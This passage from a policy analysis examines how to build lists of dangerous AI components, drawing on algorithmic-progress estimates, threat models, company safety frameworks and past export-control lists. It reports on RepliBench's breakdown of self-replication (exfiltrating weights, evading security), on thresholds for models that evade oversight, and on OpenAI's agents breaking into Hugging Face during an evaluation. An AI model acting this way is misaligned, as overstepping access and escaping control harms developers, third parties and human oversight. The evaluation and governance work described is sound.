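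They compared models using published results, looking for cases in which an enhanced model had beaten a larger one without the enhancement, and ran no experiments of their own. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, did better than GPT-3 at mathematics and factual questions. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Many of the figures are lower bounds like this one, and they describe models that are now several generations old.

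Gains also vary widely with the test. Training a model on human examples and preferences, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tasks, and none on many others. A list therefore couldn't represent this technique with a single number.

Another difficulty is that the gain counts only training compute, although some techniques use more compute at inference instead. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model choose the best gave a gain of more than 26, but made each use of the system 200 times as expensive. A law that covers only training runs would count almost none of that expense, but it might matter to an attacker on a budget, particularly if the attack requires running the model millions of times.

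Reasoning training is the most important post-training technique to appear since then, but the evidence on it is limited. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that early reasoning models gained roughly a factor of 10 on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science. Gundlach and colleagues add that inference with such models costs substantially more, so part of that gain comes from compute the user pays for.

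Nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with scale the way Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. Forethought expects the gain to grow with scale because reinforcement learning rewards a model's successes, so a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything, and small models often don't. Studies also report that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Measuring the effect of scale would be difficult because reasoning training comes last in a long sequence of steps that all affect the result.

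*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) directly compares the gains from better data with those from better model design. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took one openly published model design and one public dataset for each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on many combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 model design to the 2025 design.

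The older dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer one was made by filtering much larger collections of web pages with a classifier trained to predict what would improve a model. This suggests that a list of components should include methods for selecting data as well as datasets.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains don't multiply when expressed as compute. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives about 44, whereas the joint improvement they measured, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall among changes to the network.

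The gain from better data may also shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully selected data, while large models can learn from a lot of mediocre text. Patel and Han consider this plausible, and Forethought cites a paper that concludes that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Data could therefore matter more than model design for small developers but not for those at the frontier.

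### How fast algorithms improve overall

Whoever maintains a list may also want to know how quickly all techniques together reduce the compute needed for a capability, because this determines how soon a list or threshold goes out of date. Published estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40.

Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula in which loss falls as models and datasets grow, and each year has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in both. The compute required for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell roughly threefold a year. They extrapolate that rate to a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. But they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

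*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, then uses an S-shaped curve to predict the model's score from the difference between them. The predicted score is 50% when the two are equal. The paper also uses this scale to estimate how much less compute newer models need to reach the same capability.

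MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a simpler approach with models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median line gives a 16-fold improvement a year, and a subjectively weighted average gives about 60-fold.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated uncertainty | What it covers |
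|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× | Public model designs and datasets, small training runs |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1× | 485× to 35,860× for the whole period | Selected pre-training changes, extrapolated to large runs |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (recalculated later) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | about 6× | 2× to 50× | Mostly pre-training |
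| Epoch AI | about 10× | 2× to 50× | Best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a forecast of 20× | Catching up with existing capabilities, including post-training |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's estimate includes post-training and covers a period when reasoning models appeared, while Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training from their 2024 estimate. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Distillation greatly reduces that compute. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which distillation wouldn't have helped anyone build.

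Estimates that agree can still be misleading if they measure different things. A forum essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looks at three well-known estimates with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. It argues that the match is a coincidence, because two of them concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

The data are also poor. Companies often don't disclose training compute, and extrapolating from a few models can produce absurd results. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year. Statistical models avoid such results but need strong assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that all developers have equally good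 algorithms at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The choice of baseline also affects the result, even with perfect data. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers is assumed to stay constant at twofold. The design doesn't change after the first model, so the 63% growth comes entirely from using more compute.

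The right rate to use depends on the decision. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a threshold meant to stop more actors from reaching a capability that already exists, and the high estimates deserve serious consideration even though they rest on few models. The lower estimates are probably a better guide for a capability that no model has yet, because there is nothing to distil it from. No single published rate would justify setting a threshold several years in advance.

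### What the measure leaves out

None of these studies tested a dangerous capability. They measured loss on ordinary text or scores on general benchmarks, and a technique that barely affects either could still matter a great deal for a particular harm. For example, a dataset called the Pile did much worse in Patel and Han's tests than the older collection of Reddit links. The Pile includes medical and scientific papers, program code and patents, which don't help much with multiple-choice questions about everyday English but are probably more useful than the Reddit collection for cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

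A laboratory could roughly estimate a technique's selectivity at moderate cost. It would repeat an ablation with a test of finding software flaws, then compare the gain with the gain on ordinary programming. The result would still depend on how well the test represents a real attack.

Compute-equivalent gain also cannot rank a technique that makes a capability possible for the first time. In that case the old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's performance, so no amount of compute will make up the difference, and the gain is infinite or undefined. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case, which is reasonable when the subject is training efficiency, but these techniques matter most to anyone keeping a list of components that enable dangerous capabilities.

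Other techniques make large training runs feasible without reducing the number of operations. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of better model designs. Larger models trained for longer tend to fail, for example because the adjustments to the weights grow out of control or the processors run out of memory. Many of the best-known innovations prevent such failures. Small experiments don't run into these problems, so the innovations appear to be worth little when tested there.

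The right baseline for a component list is the best method the actor already has. Researchers have usually chosen a historical baseline because they wanted to explain a decade of progress. The transformer shows a large gain over such a baseline, but every serious developer has had transformers for years. A 1.5-fold gain over current practice is more informative for someone maintaining the list than a 300-fold gain over a design that nobody would use today.

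These measurements don't cover unpublished methods. Patel and Han used open designs and public datasets. Gundlach and colleagues tested techniques from the research literature, and they acknowledge that less widely known innovations may account for part of the progress they can't explain. A frontier laboratory is least likely to publish the methods it considers its greatest advantage, and outsiders can at best infer from a model's performance that the laboratory must have used something new.

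Finally, these rankings concern techniques whose value is already known. Using the measure for prediction would mean testing new techniques at small scale and extrapolating. An early test of the transformer at the small end of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would have shown a gain in single figures, and Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. But Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A list based on small tests would therefore include some techniques that don't belong on it and miss some of the most important ones. Larger tests would reduce both kinds of error, but they take compute that few organisations outside the frontier laboratories have.

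## Working back from a harm to the abilities it requires

One way to find entries for a component list is to start from a harm and work back to the abilities it requires. Safety teams call a written-out path from an AI system to a harm a "threat model". The other way is to start from a technique and measure the performance it adds, as measurements of training efficiency do.

The analyst first picks a harm and an actor who might cause it, which could be a person, a state or the AI system itself. She writes out the steps, including any alternative ways to complete one, and notes which abilities each step takes. These narrower, testable abilities are called precursor abilities. Then she crosses out every ability that the actor already has or can easily get elsewhere. The remaining abilities are the bottlenecks and the candidates for the list.

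Suppose a harm requires abilities P and Q, and also either R or S. If the actor already has P and can hire someone with S, the actor still needs only Q. An analyst who overlooked S would also list R, and a government that restricted R would gain nothing.

Deciding which abilities to cross out takes the most judgement. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) points out that a model doesn't need every ability itself, because people or other AI systems can supply some of them. Whether an ability is a bottleneck therefore depends on the actor and the date, as in the working definition of an enabling component.

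Working back from a harm identifies the abilities it requires, but a component list also needs the techniques and datasets behind those abilities. If a harm requires the ability to keep working on a task for days, for example, someone still has to find out which training methods or scaffolding produce that ability. Ablation experiments that test for the ability could help identify them.

### Self-replication taken apart

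Self-replication, in which an AI model makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet, is a well-documented example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks it as one of the abilities a model would need before humanity could lose control of powerful AI. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls such a loss of control hypothetical but potentially catastrophic.

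In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues at the institute divided self-replication into four stages. The model has to obtain resources such as money and computing power, copy its weights out of the developer's systems, get the copy running on new machines, and keep it running for a long time. The team wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, with easier and harder variants. One family might test whether the model can copy weights past weak security and then past stronger protections.

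Of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variants counted. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is much higher than the chance of succeeding on the first. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a score of 50% corresponds to about a 7% chance of success on each attempt.

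The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and get past simple security to copy model weights. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies run on customers, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

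These two bottlenecks call for different responses. Better training or scaffolding could enable a model to maintain a long-running copy of itself, so a component list could sensibly include techniques for that. Other organisations control identity checks, and a human accomplice could pass them on the model's behalf. Listing an AI technique would do little to prevent that, and stricter checks would probably do more.

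The gaps have since narrowed. The institute's later report put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. It also found that the underlying abilities were improving only in controlled, simplified environments, so the 60% doesn't mean a model would succeed six times in ten on the open internet. But a list of missing abilities from early 2025 would have needed revision by the end of that year.

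### Testing around dangerous knowledge

For some harms, a detailed list of steps would itself be dangerous. Nobody should publish a test on how to make a biological weapon, even to find out whether a model would pass. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry.

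The questions avoid the most hazardous knowledge and cover related knowledge instead. Some concern precursors, which a person would have to learn first. Others concern neighbours, which are similar but less dangerous topics, or components, which are harmless parts of something hazardous. Specialists wrote the questions and removed sensitive material before release. The assumption is that a model that knows the related material well probably knows the dangerous material too.

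Li and colleagues also used the benchmark to test unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model. Their method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But it knew noticeably less about virology and computer security, which makes it less useful to doctors and to people who defend networks.

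A test of neighbouring knowledge is most useful as a proxy for dangerous knowledge when nobody is trying to lower the score. If a developer removes the neighbouring knowledge from a model, a low score shows that the removal worked, but the model may still have the dangerous knowledge. The questions also test recall, and a person can know every component of a laboratory procedure and still fail to carry it out. A high score is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself, but it is a reason to run a more realistic test.

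### How companies arrive at their lists

Shevlane and colleagues gave an early list of nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Some entries, such as weapons acquisition, are close to a harm, while long-horizon planning is a precursor to almost all the others.

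Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was narrower. A tripwire capability is one for which a developer commits to having certain protections in place once a model has it. Karnofsky wanted each one to be plausibly connected to severe harm. His candidates included guiding a non-expert through making a weapon of mass destruction, greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws, and automating AI research.

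The current company frameworks resemble these lists, but they differ in how an entry qualifies.

| Framework | How an entry qualifies | Main entries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The capability meets five written criteria | Tracked: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement. For research: self-replication, hiding abilities in tests, evading safeguards and others |
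| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | It belongs to the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; accelerating or automating AI research |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | It would call for stronger safeguards; periodic reports explain the choice of threat models | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
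| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, version 1.0 (July 2025) | Analysts combine deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability | Cyberattack, biology and chemistry, manipulation, AI research, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rule for which capabilities to include. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. "Plausible" means that OpenAI can identify a causal path to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

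Requiring a danger to be measurable could keep a serious one off the list merely because nobody has built a test for it. OpenAI partly avoids this with a second group, Research Categories, for capabilities such as self-replication that it doesn't yet understand or can't yet test well. A component list could likewise have a section for suspected components that lack good evidence.

Regulation also influences the lists. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) wrote that document to align with Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names both risks. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, though *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging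 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the closest to the method described here. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause it. But the published levels mostly describe the result. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, when it can help enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. This doesn't specify which abilities Google DeepMind thinks are the bottlenecks.

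The April 2026 version added "tracked capability levels" for lesser dangers, and one of these does name precursor abilities. It describes a model with enough situational awareness to find and use details of its own deployment, and enough stealth to get around basic oversight. A model with both abilities might undermine human control in many ways, and Google DeepMind can test for the abilities without predicting which way the model would use.

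According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set required safeguards for each capability level and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. None is specifically about cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have an entry for them.

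Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons contains the clearest bottleneck analysis in any of the company frameworks. A model crosses it by replacing "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". Anthropic describes the actor as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and says that perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have the scarce expertise. An outside biologist could dispute any of these details, so the threshold is much easier to check than one that only mentions severe harm.

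All three companies also compare a new model with a fixed baseline, though each uses a different one. Anthropic compares it, for this threshold, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI at all. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small improvements from going unnoticed, because a model that adds little to last year's model may still add a great deal to what people could do in 2021.

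Google DeepMind relaxes this when it decides whether remaining risk is acceptable. It may take into account that other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several companies reasoning this way could weaken their standards together.

In their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, consider the circumstances in which a model is used as well as its abilities. The ability to run commands is a minor concern in an isolated test environment but a larger one on a company's network. The threat might come from a criminal user or from the model itself. In a companion report that year, the laboratory tested models in seven areas and found that none had crossed its "red lines", the levels it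 considers intolerable.

None of these four frameworks lists the techniques or datasets that would supply a missing ability. Someone maintaining a component list can still use them to decide where to start looking, provided the frameworks' capability lists are well founded.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, examined those foundations in a December 2025 review that scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion in that area would have scored 47%. SaferAI also found that G42 did not document how it arrived at its two-entry "initial list".

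The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that aviation developed over decades. SaferAI also scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how well the company carries it out. The review predates the 2026 versions of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks. The complaint about G42 holds under any standard, though, because nobody can correct a list without knowing the reasoning behind it.

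### Routes that nobody wrote down

Working backwards finds only the routes that somebody thinks of. A threat model that starts with a product's release, for example, misses harm that occurs while the developer is still testing the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. An attacker can also skip a step by using someone else's account or another model's ability.

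Working back from a harm can miss routes that nobody has thought of. Testers can look for these by exploring a model without a fixed list of harms. SaferAI rated companies on their commitments to do this, and most scored close to zero. Evaluators can also test for abilities that many routes require, as Google DeepMind does with stealth. A model that can't keep to a plan for more than an hour will fail on most long routes, including ones nobody has described.

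However, shared precursors are usually less selective. Long-horizon planning, for example, helps with an ordinary software project as well as with a cyberattack. Such abilities are worth testing for widely but restricting only rarely. Narrower bottlenecks, such as scarce weapons expertise, are better candidates for restriction, but their usefulness depends more on whether the analyst has found the right route to the harm.

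Experts can also miss the same things. The company frameworks overlap heavily on weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately. Shevlane and colleagues included researchers from several of the companies that later wrote frameworks, and companies read each other's documents.

A partial remedy is to have teams from different fields write out the steps separately and then compare them. Outside reviewers could then question the parts on which the teams disagree. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) at least makes the issue explicit by listing "threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticises DeepMind's framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external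 accountability.

### From passing the parts to doing the whole

Even if the analyst has found all the steps and a model passes a test for each, the model may still fail at the complete task. It has to choose the right step at the right time, carry results from one step to the next and detect its own mistakes, and separate tests may not measure any of these abilities.

Component scores set upper and lower bounds on the model's chance of completing every step a harm requires. If there are *n* steps and the model completes step *i* with probability *p*ᵢ under realistic conditions, its chance of completing them all is at most the smallest *p*ᵢ and at least the sum of the *p*ᵢ minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that number is negative. If the model has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps, its overall chance is between 60% and 90%. At 50% per step, the overall chance is between zero and 50%.

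A low score on a step that has no substitute is good evidence that the model can't yet do the whole task. Middling scores on every step are weak evidence either way. Even a low score doesn't rule out the harm if a person can do the hard step instead. An attacker may also use better prompts or scaffolding than the testers did, so the evidence depends on testers getting the best performance they can from the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found commitments on this in only 7 of 12 company policies.

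Retries matter just as much. A model that completes each of four independent stages 7% of the time, the rate that corresponds to a 50% score on RepliBench, succeeds about once in 42,000 tries if one mistake ends the attempt. If it gets ten chances at each stage, it succeeds about once in 15. An attempt at self-replication is therefore much less likely to succeed if the first error triggers an alarm than if nobody notices.

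There is little direct evidence on how well component scores predict complete success. The best comes from AI research, where companies can watch models at work. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, but Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't easily take over an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that the model had reached its threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

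The survey may have been wrong, and 16 of the developer's employees are a weak basis for such a judgement. But the tests could no longer confirm or refute its result. Once a model passes every component test, the evaluator has to write harder tests or look for evidence about the whole task.

The UK AI Security Institute tests precursor abilities and also runs simplified versions of complete self-replication and of AI research. It has also run its biology tests in a real laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI help were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a hazardous task as those with only the internet. This result is more informative than a multiple-choice score, though a feasible protocol is only one step towards a weapon.

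For AI research, companies can also measure overall progress directly, as well as the component abilities. Google DeepMind may use evidence of its own progress, because it thinks no outsider is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year multiplies effective training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

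Such evidence tends to arrive late, because the research behind a faster trend is done before the trend becomes visible. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

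The main reason to keep using component tests, despite their weak predictions, is that they can give earlier warning. A model's failure on a test of a true bottleneck can justify waiting. When a model starts to pass, whoever maintains the list has reason to find out which technique made the difference and to arrange a test of the complete task, but not to assume that the harm is now possible.

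## What earlier control lists show about listing technologies

Governments have kept lists of dangerous technologies since the 1940s, and their records show what happens to an entry once it is listed. Most of these lists cover weapons, germs or software, but the people who maintained them faced problems that would also arise with a list of AI components, such as how narrowly to word an entry and how to remove an outdated one.

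### Nuclear secrets and nuclear equipment

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 protected nuclear secrets without listing them. It created a category, Restricted Data, for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power with it. Such information was secret as soon as it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone, so it became known as "born secret". The Atomic Energy Commission could release whatever it judged safe to publish, so in effect officials kept a list of what was no longer restricted. The Department of Energy, which later took over the task, has published compilations of these decisions going back to 1946.

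This approach doesn't require anyone to predict which discoveries will be dangerous, but it keeps harmless work secret until an official releases it. Congress rewrote the law in 1954, partly because private companies couldn't build nuclear power stations without access to restricted information.

Countries that exported nuclear equipment listed specific items instead. A group of them called the Zangger Committee published a list in 1974. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed in response to India's nuclear test that year, published a similar one in 1978. These are called "trigger lists" because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for international inspections in the receiving country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can change its list only if all its members agree.

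The entries can be exact. The group's list of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) covers maraging steel, a material for uranium centrifuges, only if the steel can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals. A steel company can measure that, so it knows whether the rule applies. But the group adopted the dual-use list only in 1992, 14 years after the trigger list, and only after inspectors discovered that Iraq's secret weapons programme had bought industrial equipment that the trigger list didn't cover.

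### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The closest precedent for a component list is a list that the US Department of Defense kept from 1980. The idea came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the department. The task force, led by the electronics executive J. Fred Bucy, argued that controlling "design and manufacturing know-how" was vital to American technological superiority (Defense Science Board, 1976). Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to identify critical technologies so that the Commerce Department could consider them for export control.

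A research centre working for the Defense Department organised volunteers from government, industry and universities into groups, each responsible for a section such as aeronautics or lasers. The volunteers had to decide which technologies were critical and at what level of performance. *Defense Technologies* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nine of the 20 sections had gone ten years without an update, although the department aimed to update each one every four years.

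The checks on new entries were weak too. The department sent proposed updates to 20 of its offices but didn't tell them what had changed since the last version. Eight offices told GAO they lacked the expertise to judge whether the list was complete or accurate, and five never commented. If an office said nothing for 30 days, programme officials assumed it agreed. They cited the shortage of comments as a sign that the process was working well.

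As a result, the list still described some microprocessors as critical after the Commerce Department had stopped controlling them. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to use the list for export decisions and to treat it as a desk reference at most.

The department tried to repair the list. It doubled the annual budget to $4 million, updated every section at least once and, in 2008, ordered updates every two years. It also asked for a repeatable method of deciding whether a technology was critical. But in 2011 it cut the budget to about $1.5 million and stopped updating the list, according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013). By then the list had more than 500 data sheets, and export officials were asking their own contacts for advice instead of consulting the list.

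Some people did find the list useful. Engineers who protect weapons against tampering had built it into a software tool, and counter-espionage staff used it to trace connections between technologies that foreign spies wanted. When the updates stopped, one programme started writing its own reference.

The legal requirement to keep the list remained after the list itself had lapsed. The Defense Department asked for relief from the requirement in 2015, but the Commerce Department objected. A year later, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2016) called the list "ineffective" and found that staff were using the State Department's Munitions List and the Commerce Control List to determine what was critical. This was circular, because the Defense Department's list was supposed to guide the Commerce Department's decisions about what to control. Congress has since required a new list of critical technologies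 and research areas in a defence law for fiscal year 2019, as GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* explains.

Lack of money was part of the problem. In 2005 the programme had about $2 million a year to follow 20 fields, while the Army alone spent about $1.7 billion on science and technology. But the Commerce Department had complained by 1982 that the list was too vague for daily use, and export officials still didn't rely on it after the budget doubled. The more basic problem was probably that nobody needed the list to make a decision. Officials could process a licence without it, and they risked relying on old information if they followed it.

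### Encryption on the Munitions List

The US government began treating encryption as a munition in 1954, so exporters needed the State Department's approval. The National Academies note that the arms regulations of that year covered the items on the Munitions List and also any technology that "advances the state of the art" in an area of military importance. This general criterion let the State Department control technologies that the list had missed.

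Neither fit well once encryption became a commercial product. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and the RSA algorithm soon made the idea practical. Banks needed encryption, and later online shoppers did too. From 1992, the government gave quick approval to certain mass-market programs if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, took three and a half hours to break one using a network of ordinary workstations.

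The limit was meant to keep the encryption in exported products weak enough for American intelligence to break. As computers improved, students could break it too, and foreign customers had little reason to buy the products. The limit therefore became too strict as computing got cheaper, whereas a training-compute threshold becomes too lax as algorithms improve.

The entry also led to odd results. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but that a disk containing source code printed in the book was a munition, even though a foreign programmer could type in the same code from the printed page.

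President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List in November 1996, under pressure from software companies and privacy campaigners. At the time, a court was treating source code as protected speech. Exporters still needed licences for many products until the government dropped most of these requirements in 2000, 24 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that many websites still supported the weakened "export-grade" encryption and that attackers could make browsers use it.

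The controls had some success by their own standard, since they probably delayed the use of strong encryption abroad. The mathematics was public, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Outsiders can't tell how much intelligence the United States gained from the delay, so it is hard for them to judge whether the controls did more good than harm.

### Organisms or experiments

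The US select agent list names dangerous germs and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin. It began with a 1996 law that regulated their transfer between laboratories. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession, so a laboratory that keeps a listed agent has to register. The health and agriculture departments maintain the list and must review it at least every two years. They also enforce it, so an outdated entry creates problems for the officials who can remove it.

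A list of organisms is easy to apply because laboratories know which organisms they hold. But such a list would not have covered an experiment that Australian researchers reported in 2001. They were trying to develop a contraceptive for controlling pests when they added a gene to mousepox, a virus that doesn't infect people, and found that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The worry was that someone might alter a human virus in a similar way.

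In 2004, a committee of the National Research Council, under the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed watching for kinds of experiment instead. It named seven "experiments of concern":

- making a vaccine ineffective
- making a germ resistant to drugs
- making it more virulent
- making it spread more easily
- changing which species it infects
- helping it escape detection
- making it easier to use as a weapon

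Supporters of this approach argue that danger comes from what an organism can do, and that its name is a poor guide to that once researchers can alter it. The case for listing organisms is mostly practical. A laboratory can check which organisms it has before work begins, but it can only predict an experiment's result. The mousepox result, for example, surprised the team that ran the experiment. Scientists who want to continue their work may also be inclined to predict that the result will be harmless.

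US policy has moved back and forth between the two. A 2012 policy, adopted after an outcry over experiments with bird flu, required a review only if a project involved both one of 15 listed agents and one of seven listed kinds of experiment. This kept the number of reviews manageable, but work on mousepox would still have gone unreviewed because mousepox wasn't one of the 15 agents. In 2017 the government added a more general criterion for funding decisions, which applied to research expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic germ, whether or not the germ was on a list. Only a handful of projects ever reached the review panel, and critics suspected that funding officials were referring too few.

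The White House widened the policy in 2024, effective 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in the meantime. The deadline passed without a replacement, so after two decades of work on the criteria, laboratories had to follow an order to stop some research without a settled definition of which research it covered.

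One entry on the select agent list combines the two approaches. Since 2021, it has covered viruses made by adding virulence factors from the original SARS virus to the virus that causes COVID-19. The entry applies only to the combination, just as an entry for scaffolding around a capable AI model would apply only to the scaffolding and model together.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Its members adopt changes unanimously, and each then writes them into its own law. In December 2013 they added an entry on "intrusion software", mainly because companies were selling hacking tools to repressive governments.

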